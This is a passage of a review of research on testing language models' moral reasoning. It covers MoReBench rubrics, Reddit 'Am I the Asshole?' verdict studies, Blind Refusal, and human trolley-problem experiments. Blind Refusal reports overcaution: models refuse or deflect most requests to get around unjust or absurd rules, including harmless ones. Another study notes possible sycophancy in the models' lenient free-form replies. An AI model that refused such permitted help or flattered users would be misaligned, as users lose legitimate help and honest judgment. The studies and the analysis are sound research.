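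These explanations can overlap, as they do for Claude. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character", instead of hard-coding a list of rules. That sounds more like virtue ethics than deontology. But the constitution also sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. A model that meets them will refuse to tell many convenient lies, so it will look like a deontologist on Philosophy Bench. It will also be following company policy, since Anthropic wrote the constitution.

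OpenAI's models may refuse for a different reason. Lazar thinks their indiscriminate refusals in "Blind Refusal" probably come from OpenAI's model spec, the company's written guidance on how its models should behave. If so, a GPT model and a Claude model could refuse the same request because of very different training.

Controlled pairs of requests can rule out some of these explanations. If the assistant writes the misleading letter once it is clear that nobody could be harmed, its earlier refusal probably depended on expected harm. If it writes the letter when the system prompt includes a company policy permitting such letters, policy probably mattered. However, a policy that the company has trained into the model may still affect its responses however the prompt is changed.

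Duty and character are much harder to separate. A test can ask for a letter that contains only true sentences but leaves a false impression, such as one that praises the colleague's care with money in the one month when nothing went wrong. An assistant that follows a rule against false statements can write this letter, but an honest person would not. However, many deontologists believe in a duty not to deceive, which also forbids the letter, so the test distinguishes honest character only from the narrow rule against false statements.

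*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains models on four constitutions, so the researchers don't have to infer which theory each model was given. The consequentialist constitution draws on Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and the deontological one draws on Kant. The other two are called "Virtuous" and "Subordinate". The researchers used similar prompts and equal numbers of examples for each model, so the main difference between the models should be the constitution.

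Researchers could use models like these to check a benchmark. If the subordinate model mostly defers to people, as its name suggests, and scores the same as the consequentialist model, the benchmark doesn't distinguish obedience from consequentialism. If all four models instead get clearly different scores, a commercial model that scores close to the deontological one has behaved like a model trained on Kantian principles. That finding is more informative than a label from three judges, but it wouldn't show that the two models refuse for the same reason.

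### Grading the reasoning in MoReBench

Another response to this problem is to grade how a model reasons about a dilemma. *MoReBench* does this for 1,000 scenarios. In 58.6% of them, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the other 41.4%, the model is an agent that must decide for itself, such as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

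The advice scenarios come mostly from a collection of everyday dilemmas, and the agent scenarios mostly from a collection of high-stakes safety tests. If a model scores differently in the two roles, the cause could therefore be the stakes rather than the role. The model-written versions that heighten the tension do so by adding factors, and therefore context, whereas a trolley-style case would remove context.

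For each scenario, a specialist in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and a second specialist reviewed it. Fifty-three specialists took part, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A rubric for the reference letter might give +3 for recognising that the new employer will rely on the letter, +2 for suggesting kind but truthful wording, and −3 for advising the manager to invent a spotless record. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one gets full marks.

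To check that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion, the researchers asked two groups of experts to write good arguments for opposite sides of 30 cases. The two groups' arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. The rubrics have an important advantage over a forced choice because a model can get a high score for defending either option.

The main results cover the "thinking traces" that 14 reasoning models produced before answering. Averaged across models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Larger models did not reliably outscore smaller ones from the same family, and the scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics and coding.

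Two older Claude models satisfied only 32% and 39% of the criteria about helpful outcomes. The researchers found in the traces that these models often offered a detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. In the −1, 0, +1 scheme, a vague compromise like this would get the same zero as a carefully worked-out one.

### Scores by theory

In the 150 cases that assign one of five theories, models averaged 65.9 for Kant's deontology, 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics. They averaged 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are those self-interested people would agree to. Scores for T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject, ranged from 41.3 to 72.

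*MoReBench* describes this as partiality towards utilitarianism and deontology, and suggests that it may come from training or from how often academic writers discuss the two theories. "Partiality" is misleading, because the researchers told the models which theory to use. The scores measure how well a model can argue as a Kantian when asked, which it can do without favouring Kantian ethics.

The comparison is also weakened by the fact that each theory had its own 30 scenarios and its own rubrics. The statistical test adjusted for some models being better than others, but not for some scenarios being harder or some rubrics stricter. A gap of seven or eight points between deontology and virtue ethics could reflect either. Giving models the same 30 scenarios under all five theories would remove the differences in scenario difficulty, but not in rubric strictness.

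Virtue ethics produced an unusually wide range of scores, from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. As with verdicts, the theory may be harder to turn into clear instructions than a ban on lying or a sum of benefits. Part of the gap may also arise because Qwen's developers release its actual thinking traces, while companies with closed models usually provide summaries, which can leave out considerations that would have met a criterion.

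Gemini 2.5 Pro's results support this suspicion. Its traces were among the worst of the 14 models on the main benchmark. But when Zhu and Lazar (2026) graded models' final responses against the same experts' rubrics in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13, with a score of 75.1.

### The dispute over the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar object to the pessimistic conclusion that people have drawn from scores like these. They point out that the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had to write an analysis. A person answering a friend's question wouldn't normally mention twenty considerations.

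They therefore gave seven models the philosophers' task and had them write rubrics for 100 of the cases. A judge model then checked how much of the human rubrics the model-written ones contained. These are the results for four of the seven:

| Model | Share of the human rubric covered by its own rubric | Score of its open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
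| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |

This is good evidence that models can name most of the considerations that a philosopher would. Lazar draws a stronger conclusion, that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". The last row of the table is a reason for caution. LLaMA 3.1 8B is a small, old model, yet its rubrics covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while its answers scored 18 points lower. Almost any model seems able to list considerations. Models differ mostly in how well they select from the list and reach a conclusion, which is also what a user with a moral problem needs help with.

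The second part of the reply concerns how the philosophers worded their criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should cover one point and reflect what most good responses would include. Zhu and Lazar found that many criteria bundle several requirements or add demanding words such as "honestly". They looked at 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a human and one by a model, that made much the same point about the same case. Models' answers met the human-written version 81.4% of the time and the model-written version 89.4%.

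They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite every human criterion it judged too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. (That score is unrelated to Claude's 89.0% in the table, which measures how much of a human rubric Claude's own rubric covered.) The two models involved in the rewriting had gains close to the average of 18.4 points, with GPT-5.4 rising by 19.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.3.

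The rewriting shows that the scores depend heavily on wording, but it doesn't show which wording is better. A general criterion is easier to meet than a specific one, so scores were bound to rise. Suppose a philosopher wrote that a good answer "explains that hiding the double payment could lead to the same mistake at the new firm", and this was rewritten as "considers the effects on the new employer". The second version is fairer to a model that reasons about the problem differently, but an answer could also meet it by mentioning the employer in passing and saying nothing useful.

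The new scores also separate the models less well. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4. Either small models are already good at this kind of moral analysis, as Zhu and Lazar are inclined to think, or the revised test is now too easy to show the differences between models.

They make a stronger point when they say that a score of 60 or 70% means little without knowing how people would do. *MoReBench* gives some indication, because the same judge model used the same rubrics to grade arguments by trained philosophers. Those arguments were supposed to be high-quality, but they averaged only 0.53 and 0.55. They were only about 500 words long, though, and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. To find out whether a model's 70% is a poor result, researchers would have to ask philosophers to answer the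 same prompts at the same length as the models.

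## Dilemmas taken from everyday life

Researchers can start from problems that people have really had instead of from a theory. A found case is a dilemma taken from a real source, such as an online forum, rather than written for the test. Readers have often argued about it already, so a researcher can compare a model's verdict with theirs. But because nobody designed the case to divide utilitarians from deontologists, it may not do so.

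### Ten thousand quarrels

Many of the real-life dilemmas used to test AI models come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. Readers can blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They also vote on each other's comments, and the verdict in the top-scoring comment becomes the official one.

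In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 of these posts from late 2022 and early 2023. Each model had to pick one of the five verdicts and explain it in a paragraph. All seven models are now out of date, partly because the study used older models to avoid newer ones that had probably seen the posts in training.

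In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asks her sibling to buy emergency contraception for her from a shop, and the sibling tells her to do it herself. The top comment blames the sibling for choosing a terrible moment to teach a lesson about confidence. Most of the models' responses discussed whether to help anxious people face their fears and did not address what she was trying to buy. The models gave four different verdicts, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this example for its disagreement.

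The table shows how often each model blamed only one side, and how closely its verdicts agreed with Reddit's and with each other across repeated runs. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| | Blamed the other party | Blamed the poster | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself |
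|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

The correction for chance matters because a program that always blamed the other party, without reading the posts, would match Reddit's official verdict 76.4% of the time.

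Claude Haiku gave much the same verdicts on every run but agreed with Reddit only a little more than expected by chance. This doesn't mean Claude is wrong, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, educated and liberal or libertarian, and LaCroix's objection to treating survey answers as moral truth applies to forum votes too. The disagreement between models still matters to users, since someone who describes the same quarrel to two assistants may get opposite verdicts.

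Mistral blamed everyone or no one in about three-quarters of cases, possibly because it took the label "asshole" literally. On the forum, it just means the person at fault, but Mistral often discussed whether anyone deserved such a harsh word. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that Mistral has an unusual view of responsibility.

The seven models matched Reddit commenters' judgments better as a group than individually. When more of the models blamed the poster, a larger share of commenters did too.

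### The principles in the explanations

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained classifiers to detect six themes in the explanations: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations to people one is close to, and social norms. Harm appeared most often in the models' explanations, and feelings least often. Fairness appeared more often in the models' explanations than in those of Reddit's commenters.

The models' verdicts varied with some of the themes they mentioned. GPT-4 cleared the poster 15% more often when it mentioned fairness, while Claude cleared the poster up to nearly 30% less often when it mentioned feelings. Mentioning honesty made little difference to most models' verdicts.

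Honesty could decide every one of these cases and still have no average effect on who gets the blame, because it counts against the poster when the poster lied and in the poster's favour when the other party lied. A small average effect therefore does not show that the models gave honesty little weight.

Many of these themes, like the reasons that Samway and colleagues classified, could belong to more than one ethical theory. The results therefore show which considerations a model mentions, but not which theory, if any, connects them.

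An assistant usually has to decide what to do, such as what to write in the reference letter, whereas a forum poster asks who was to blame after the fact. Someone can make a bad choice without deserving blame, for example if they relied on false information. Posts also give only the poster's side, and people who feel wronged are more likely to post, which partly explains why Reddit users clear most posters.

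### Retelling the same story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) went on to test how easily verdicts like these change. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the originals and the rewrites.

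Three rewrites changed only trivial details, such as the weather. Six added or replaced a line to sway the reader, for example by reporting that most people thought the poster had overreacted. The last two retold the story without the forum's language, one in the first person and one in the third.

Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the models' ordinary variation between runs (8.3% on average). The persuasive lines changed 10.8% and the retellings 24.3%.

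Some of the persuasive lines backfired. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his original question, three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points.

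The first-person retelling keeps the original narrator and mainly replaces the forum's phrases, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person retelling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the retellings' larger effect to point of view, but most of it seems to come from removing the forum's setting. The models also received instructions tailored to each format, which may have contributed.

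Reddit posts are an imperfect way to predict how an assistant behaves, because users would rarely describe a quarrel to an assistant in the style of a forum post. Removing that style was enough to change the verdict for about one post in five.

### From a fixed verdict to an open conversation

The same study tested the effect of format more directly by keeping the text of each post fixed and varying the instructions. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt. The last gave no instructions, so the model received only the post, as if a user had pasted it into a chat. Another model then sorted these free-form replies into the forum's categories.

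| Change from the standard test | Verdicts that changed | Posts used |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits | 7.5% | All 2,939 |
| Persuasive lines | 10.8% | All 2,939 |
| Retelling without forum language | 24.3% | All 2,939 |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 100, balanced by verdict |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% | 100, balanced by verdict |
| No instructions | 55.0% | 100, balanced by verdict |

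Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied. The last column is a reason to treat this comparison with caution. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. For the format test, the researchers selected equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so it contains many more ambiguous cases, where any change is likely to affect the verdict.

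The 55% is also less reliable because free replies are hard to label. When two people sorted a sample of them into the five categories, they agreed on only 66.1%, so some of the apparent changes must come from the labelling. Agreement was much higher (88.7%) on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the poster at all.

Even so, the change in tone is too large to dismiss. In a larger balanced sample that included rewritten posts, the models blamed only the poster in 38.2% of cases with the standard prompt and 9.2% with no instructions. On the original posts, 21% of the free replies contained no verdict. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Across all the format changes in the larger sample, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the poster to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way.

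A researcher who used only the standard prompt would expect these models to be fairly strict with users, but in conversation they gave mostly gentle replies to the same stories. The gentleness could be sycophancy. It could also be tact, since someone who has just described a family quarrel may need advice on repairing it more than a ruling. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that forcing a choice has a large effect on the models' responses even in everyday cases.

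Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the balanced sample.

### Finding what matters in a story

All of these tests present the moral question along with the story. *Discerning What Matters* warned, based on two experiments, that this may make models look better than they are.

For the first, Kilov and colleagues took 12 short vignettes from published collections. Three came from Fränken and colleagues' OffTheRails and three from DailyDilemmas, an early collection of everyday dilemmas that Chiu, Jiang and Choi released in 2024. They asked six models and some members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of each case, explain how much each mattered and why, recommend what the person should do, and list what further information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better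 one on each of these points.

The researchers turned the choices into a score, β, for each model, with the public's answers fixed at zero. A model's estimated chance of beating the public's answer is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o scored highest for identifying morally relevant features, with a β of 0.33, or a 58% chance of winning. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five points.

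The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that the models could not have seen in training. The scenarios mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details, and the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, from a β of 0.14 to −0.35, lowering its chance of winning from 53% to 41%. The other three models did about as well as the public.

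The decline is real but moderate, and irrelevant details may not be its only cause. The two experiments used different stories, and most of the judges came from North America in the first and from Britain in the second. The public also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer. Oddly, professional philosophers did no better than the public. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this task, but the judges may also have rewarded something other than moral insight. Lazar, one of the researchers, has since acknowledged that length and style often sway such judges.

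### The reply with 1,000 cases

Kilov and colleagues used a better test in their more optimistic follow-up, comparing models' answers to the same story with and without added distractions. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 vignettes, from which the researchers selected 1,000, covering 50 combinations of moral concerns in four social settings. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each vignette, first on its own and then with distractions.

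To compare two lists, the researchers used software that represents each feature as a string of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get similar numbers. For every feature in one list they found the closest match in the other, then averaged the results:

similarity = average over features of (similarity to the closest feature in the other list)

Unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model, while the same vignette with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, often scored no better than it would have for unrelated vignettes, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

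It could easily miss a smaller one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model lists five features of the reference letter case but leaves out the double payment when distractions are added. If the other four features match at 0.9 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.6, the similarity is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84. That is well inside the range the researchers treat as success, even though the model has left out the fact that matters most to the new employer.

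Distractions changed the number of features in most of the models' lists. Kilov and colleagues think that the models were usually dividing up the same content differently, but acknowledge that some changes could be moral differences that their measure doesn't detect. They also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same vague list every time. The measure tests whether answers stay the same, so it depends on earlier evidence that the answers to the clean vignettes were good.

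The selection of vignettes may explain part of the more encouraging result. The researchers rejected any vignette with too little moral vocabulary and favoured those that expressed their moral theme most clearly. In the earlier experiment, they had removed morally loaded language, so the two results are compatible. Models may be good at finding a moral problem described in moral terms, whatever text surrounds it, but worse at finding the same problem in neutral language, as it would appear in a manager's emails. Testing the newer models on the 12 earlier scenarios would help settle this.

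What counts as a distraction is also debatable. Some of the distracting passages come from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which warns that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". In the follow-up, two experts checked a sample of the irrelevant details and almost entirely agreed that the details made no moral difference.

Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved", but adds that the test may be too easy. According to the follow-up, its results don't show how models would behave when they have to act. Lazar again suggests using real agent logs for a harder test.

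### Rules that don't deserve obedience

Assistants face one small conflict between rules and outcomes fairly directly, when someone asks for help getting around a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests how models respond when the rule is a bad one. The researchers based their categories partly on requests from online forums, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 cases. In some, the authority has no right to make the rule. In others, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason to be an exception. To illustrate the last kind, the researchers describe a park that bans vehicles and a parent whose child uses a motorised wheelchair. A control group contains fair rules that the user has no good reason to break.

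Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with bad rules and 4.2% of the controls. So they did distinguish between the two, but usually didn't help in either.

The researchers count the other 75.4% as refusals, including "deflections", in which the model offers sympathy, general information or a legal alternative but no way around the rule. A reply that explained how to appeal against an unjust fine would count as a refusal, even if the appeal was likely to work. The researchers intended the cases to have no satisfactory answer between helping and refusing, so compromises earn no credit in this test either.

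The danger of some requests explains part of the models' caution. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be harmful in itself, though Pattison and colleagues suspect it flagged too many. In the cases it did not flag, the models still declined to help 59.6% of the time.

The GPT-5.4 models helped least, with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the bad-rule cases. Grok 4 helped with 58% of these cases, but also with 33.5% of the controls, where the rule was fair. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok is more permissive without being more discriminating. The ratio of its two rates supports this, since Grok was only 1.7 times as likely to help with a bad rule as with a fair one, while the models as a whole were almost six times as likely. The difference between the rates does not, because Grok's gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the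 average of about 20. Someone worried about help with harmful requests would care most about Grok's 33.5% rate on the controls.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases. The researchers take this as a sign that models often recognise a bad rule and refuse anyway. However, a reply counted as discussing the question even if it ended by defending the rule. Human reviewers also found that the automated judge overcounted such discussion, so the true figure is probably lower.

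As with Philosophy Bench, refusing doesn't make a model a deontologist. A Kantian could help the parent take the wheelchair into the park, and a utilitarian would agree, since nobody benefits from keeping the child out. The researchers removed any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, which probably removed most of the cases on which the two theories would disagree. For the theories to disagree, the rule would have to protect someone, and there would have to be good reason to think that breaking it would still do more good. The doctor's request to enrol a child in a cancer study comes closer to this, but few people would immediately agree on the answer.

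## What studies of people say about sacrificial choices

Psychologists debated trolley problems years before anyone posed them to a language model. They wanted to know whether someone's answer about a runaway trolley reveals how that person handles moral choices in general. Some tested this by confronting people with a real version of the dilemma and comparing what they did with what they had said.

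### Three kinds of realism

Between 2000 and 2012, behavioural scientists published at least 136 papers that discussed trolley problems, and 65 of these reported new experiments. Bauman and colleagues, who counted the papers, worried that psychologists were basing general theories of morality on a few peculiar stories. They thought the absurd settings lacked three kinds of realism, though they did not object to studying hard trade-offs.

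A study has experimental realism when participants take it seriously. Bauman and colleagues gave 84 students either the switch case or the footbridge case. They found that 63% of those who read the footbridge case thought it was at least a little funny, compared with 33% for the switch case, even though students thought pushing the man was much more wrong than flipping the switch. The survey doesn't show that amusement changed anyone's verdict. The researchers infer that it might, because in other work on humour people treat funny situations as removed from real life.

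Mundane realism is the degree to which events resemble those in people's own lives. On a seven-point scale, 223 online participants rated the footbridge dilemma 3.5 for realism and the switch dilemma 3.9. They gave 4.8 to an older dilemma popular with moral psychologists, in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, and rated short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage even more realistic.

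Bauman and colleagues suggest that the most serious problem with trolley studies could be a lack of psychological realism, which means that the same mental processes operate in a study as outside it. People with strong moral convictions usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with them. With trolley problems, the researchers found this link only among the minority of participants who considered the scenarios fairly realistic. A normal part of moral judgment seems to have been missing for the other participants.

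Removing sceptical participants doesn't fully solve the problem. Bauman and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which 5% and 12% of participants admitted they couldn't take the story seriously. The experimenters excluded them, but doubts about whether the action would work still affected the remaining participants' choices.

Bauman and colleagues recommended keeping the trade-off and changing the setting, for example to a manager deciding whom to lay off or a hospital allocating scarce treatment. Conway's similar examples in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* include a vaccine that will harm a few people and save many more.

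### Shocks to mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a dilemma that appeared to be real. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. When a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

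The 192 students who faced the cages in the laboratory had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas a week or two earlier. Another 83 rated the same dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do. Of these 83, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed it.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether the ten earlier ratings predicted each student's choice. They used an odds ratio, which is 1 when the ratings make no difference and higher when students who approve of sacrifice on paper are more likely to choose it. The ratio was 2.14 for the written version, which was statistically significant, and 1.35 for the real one, which was not. A standard conversion turns these ratios into correlations:

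d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Both results are small, about 0.21 for the written version and 0.08 for the real one. Even when everything was hypothetical, people's answers to the ten dilemmas did little to predict their answer to an eleventh, so the link with behaviour may be weak partly because any single choice is hard to predict.

The earlier answers did predict how students felt. Students who had approved of sacrifice in those answers had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less discomfort while making it. Those of them who pressed the button also pressed it sooner.

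Psychologists disagreed about how much the experiment had shown. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant link in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the links differ. They tested the difference directly, and it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the experiment was too small to settle this. It had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74, so it could easily have missed a weaker link between hypothetical answers and real choices.

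The students may also have doubted that the shocks were real. Only 12 said afterwards that they had been certain no shock would come, but on average the students were 55% sure that none would. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results, though many of the "real" choices still came from people who suspected that nothing would happen.

### What the contrast between cases is for

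According to Bostyn and Roets, Plunkett and Greene made the broader objection that trolley problems are meant to distinguish mental processes within a person, and not necessarily to explain differences between people. Psychologists want to know, for example, why the same person would throw the switch but not push the man. The leading explanation, dual-process theory, is that people deliberately weigh good and bad consequences, while a quicker emotional response makes them recoil from doing harm, and that the footbridge case provokes more of that emotion than the switch case.

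If everyone threw the switch and nobody pushed the man, researchers could not use the two cases to predict how any individual would differ from the rest, but they would still learn something about how people think. A similar argument supports testing models with controlled pairs.

Plunkett and Greene also reanalysed the mouse data. The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The association between this difference and the students' real choices fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, although it passed a one-sided test. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings may measure independent things, in which case subtracting one from the other loses information. They agree that trolley problems can be valuable without predicting behaviour.

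The contrast between cases may be weaker in people's actions than in their judgments. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe experiments in which children at a Ugandan orphanage would really lose meals. Participants could save five children's meals by making one other child lose a meal, either by clicking a switch or by dragging that child's photograph into the path of the threat. They judged dragging the photograph less permissible than clicking the switch, as in the usual trolley studies, but were not significantly less likely to do it. Colman and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the two versions had the same effect on behaviour.

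The meal experiments also complicate the finding that people are readier to make a sacrifice when the choice is real:

| Who decided, and the harm | Would redirect it (hypothetical) | Redirected it (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, lost meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, lost meals | 73% | 49% |

The students were more willing to redirect the harm when the choice was real, while the other two groups were less willing. Bostyn and Roets suggest that losing a benefit differs from suffering pain, especially since the orphanage received extra meals whatever the participants chose. Because the groups shifted in opposite directions, researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

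Verdicts can also be worth studying for their own sake. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that hypothetical dilemmas can help explain how people judge others, even though few of us will ever face such a choice. Bostyn and Roets accept that the dilemmas are useful in this way but think trolley-like situations are more common. They count every white lie as one, because it sets an active harm against a greater good. That comparison is very loose, since someone tempted to tell a white lie usually has other options and can't be sure of the outcome.

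### Shocks to people and money on the tracks

Bostyn later worked with a larger team on a version with human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two experiments with 794 participants, while an earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, covers 438. Participants first answered traditional dilemmas and then, in the laboratory, met three people wearing electrodes. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock, this time a real one, unless the participant redirected it to the third.

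The hypothetical answers predicted the real choices "moderately", according to the paper's abstract. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The descriptions suggest different degrees of confidence, but both allow for some link, so the new results are more favourable to hypothetical dilemmas than the mouse experiment was. Having to act close to the victim rather than from a distance made no significant difference to what people chose.

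Each participant then faced the same choice again, after watching the shocks. In the earlier version of the paper, 35% switched. Bostyn adds that people's first decisions did not predict their second ones. This is compatible with 65% choosing the same way twice, because if 77% of people redirected the shock each time and the two choices were unrelated, about 35% would switch (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

Many who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly. Other participants left the shock where it was because they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim, or because they thought suffering would be easier for two people together than for one alone.

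Researchers usually count doing nothing as the deontological answer. But someone who does nothing because shared pain is easier to bear is comparing outcomes, as a utilitarian would. Sharing out the shocks is also ambiguous, because it could express a duty of fairness or a belief that a shock is worse for someone who has already had one.

Dickinson (2026) found similar results with money in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, which put other participants' one-dollar bonuses on the tracks instead of people. The 301 participants saw 15 combinations of bonuses on the main and side tracks, and they knew that one combination would count for real. All of them had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier.

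People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses throughout the new one. For the six combinations that required a sacrifice, with unequal numbers of bonuses on the two tracks and at least one on each, the difference was only 7 points, with weaker evidence. The other combinations included easy ones, such as three bonuses on the main track and none on the side track, where any ethical theory would approve of pulling the lever. Some of the 13-point difference may therefore reflect how carefully people answer rather than their moral views. About 87% of participants also minimised losses in all six sacrificial combinations, which left little variation to predict.

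### Two parts of utilitarian thinking

Even if people made the same sacrifices in real life as in hypothetical cases, that wouldn't show that they were utilitarians. In 2015, the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with other signs of concern for the greater good. People who were more willing to sacrifice someone were, if anything, less inclined to give to charity and to identify with humanity as a whole.

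In a 2018 follow-up, Kahane's team divided utilitarian thinking into two parts. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers'. A consistent utilitarian accepts both. The team measured them separately with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a short set of statements that people agree or disagree with. One of the instrumental harm statements is about harming an innocent person as a necessary means of helping several others, and one of those on impartial beneficence is about giving up a leg to save a stranger's life.

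People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits tended to accept instrumental harm. Trolley problems measure only the willingness to harm, so a callous person and a committed utilitarian can get the same label.

The mouse experiment supports part of this account. Psychopathic traits correlated at 0.24 with approving of sacrifice on paper, but had no meaningful relationship with pressing the real button. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that the students who pressed it were genuinely concerned for the greater good. The absence of a link with psychopathy is only indirect evidence of that, but it suggests that a hypothetical dilemma can exaggerate the role of callousness.

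Conway, Greene and others replied to Kahane's team in 2018 that sacrificial judgments do partly reflect concern for the greater good. They relied on a method called process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. In one, harming someone prevents a greater harm. In the other, it prevents only something minor, so both utilitarianism and deontology would reject it. The method estimates someone's concern for outcomes (U) and their reluctance to harm (D) from how often they reject the harm:

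U = rejection when harm does little good − rejection when harm prevents something worse

D = rejection when harm prevents something worse / (1 − U)

Here are two people with invented answers:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm that does little good | 90% | 50% |
| Rejects harm that prevents something worse | 40% | 40% |
| Concern for outcomes (U) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reluctance to harm (D) | 0.80 | 0.44 |

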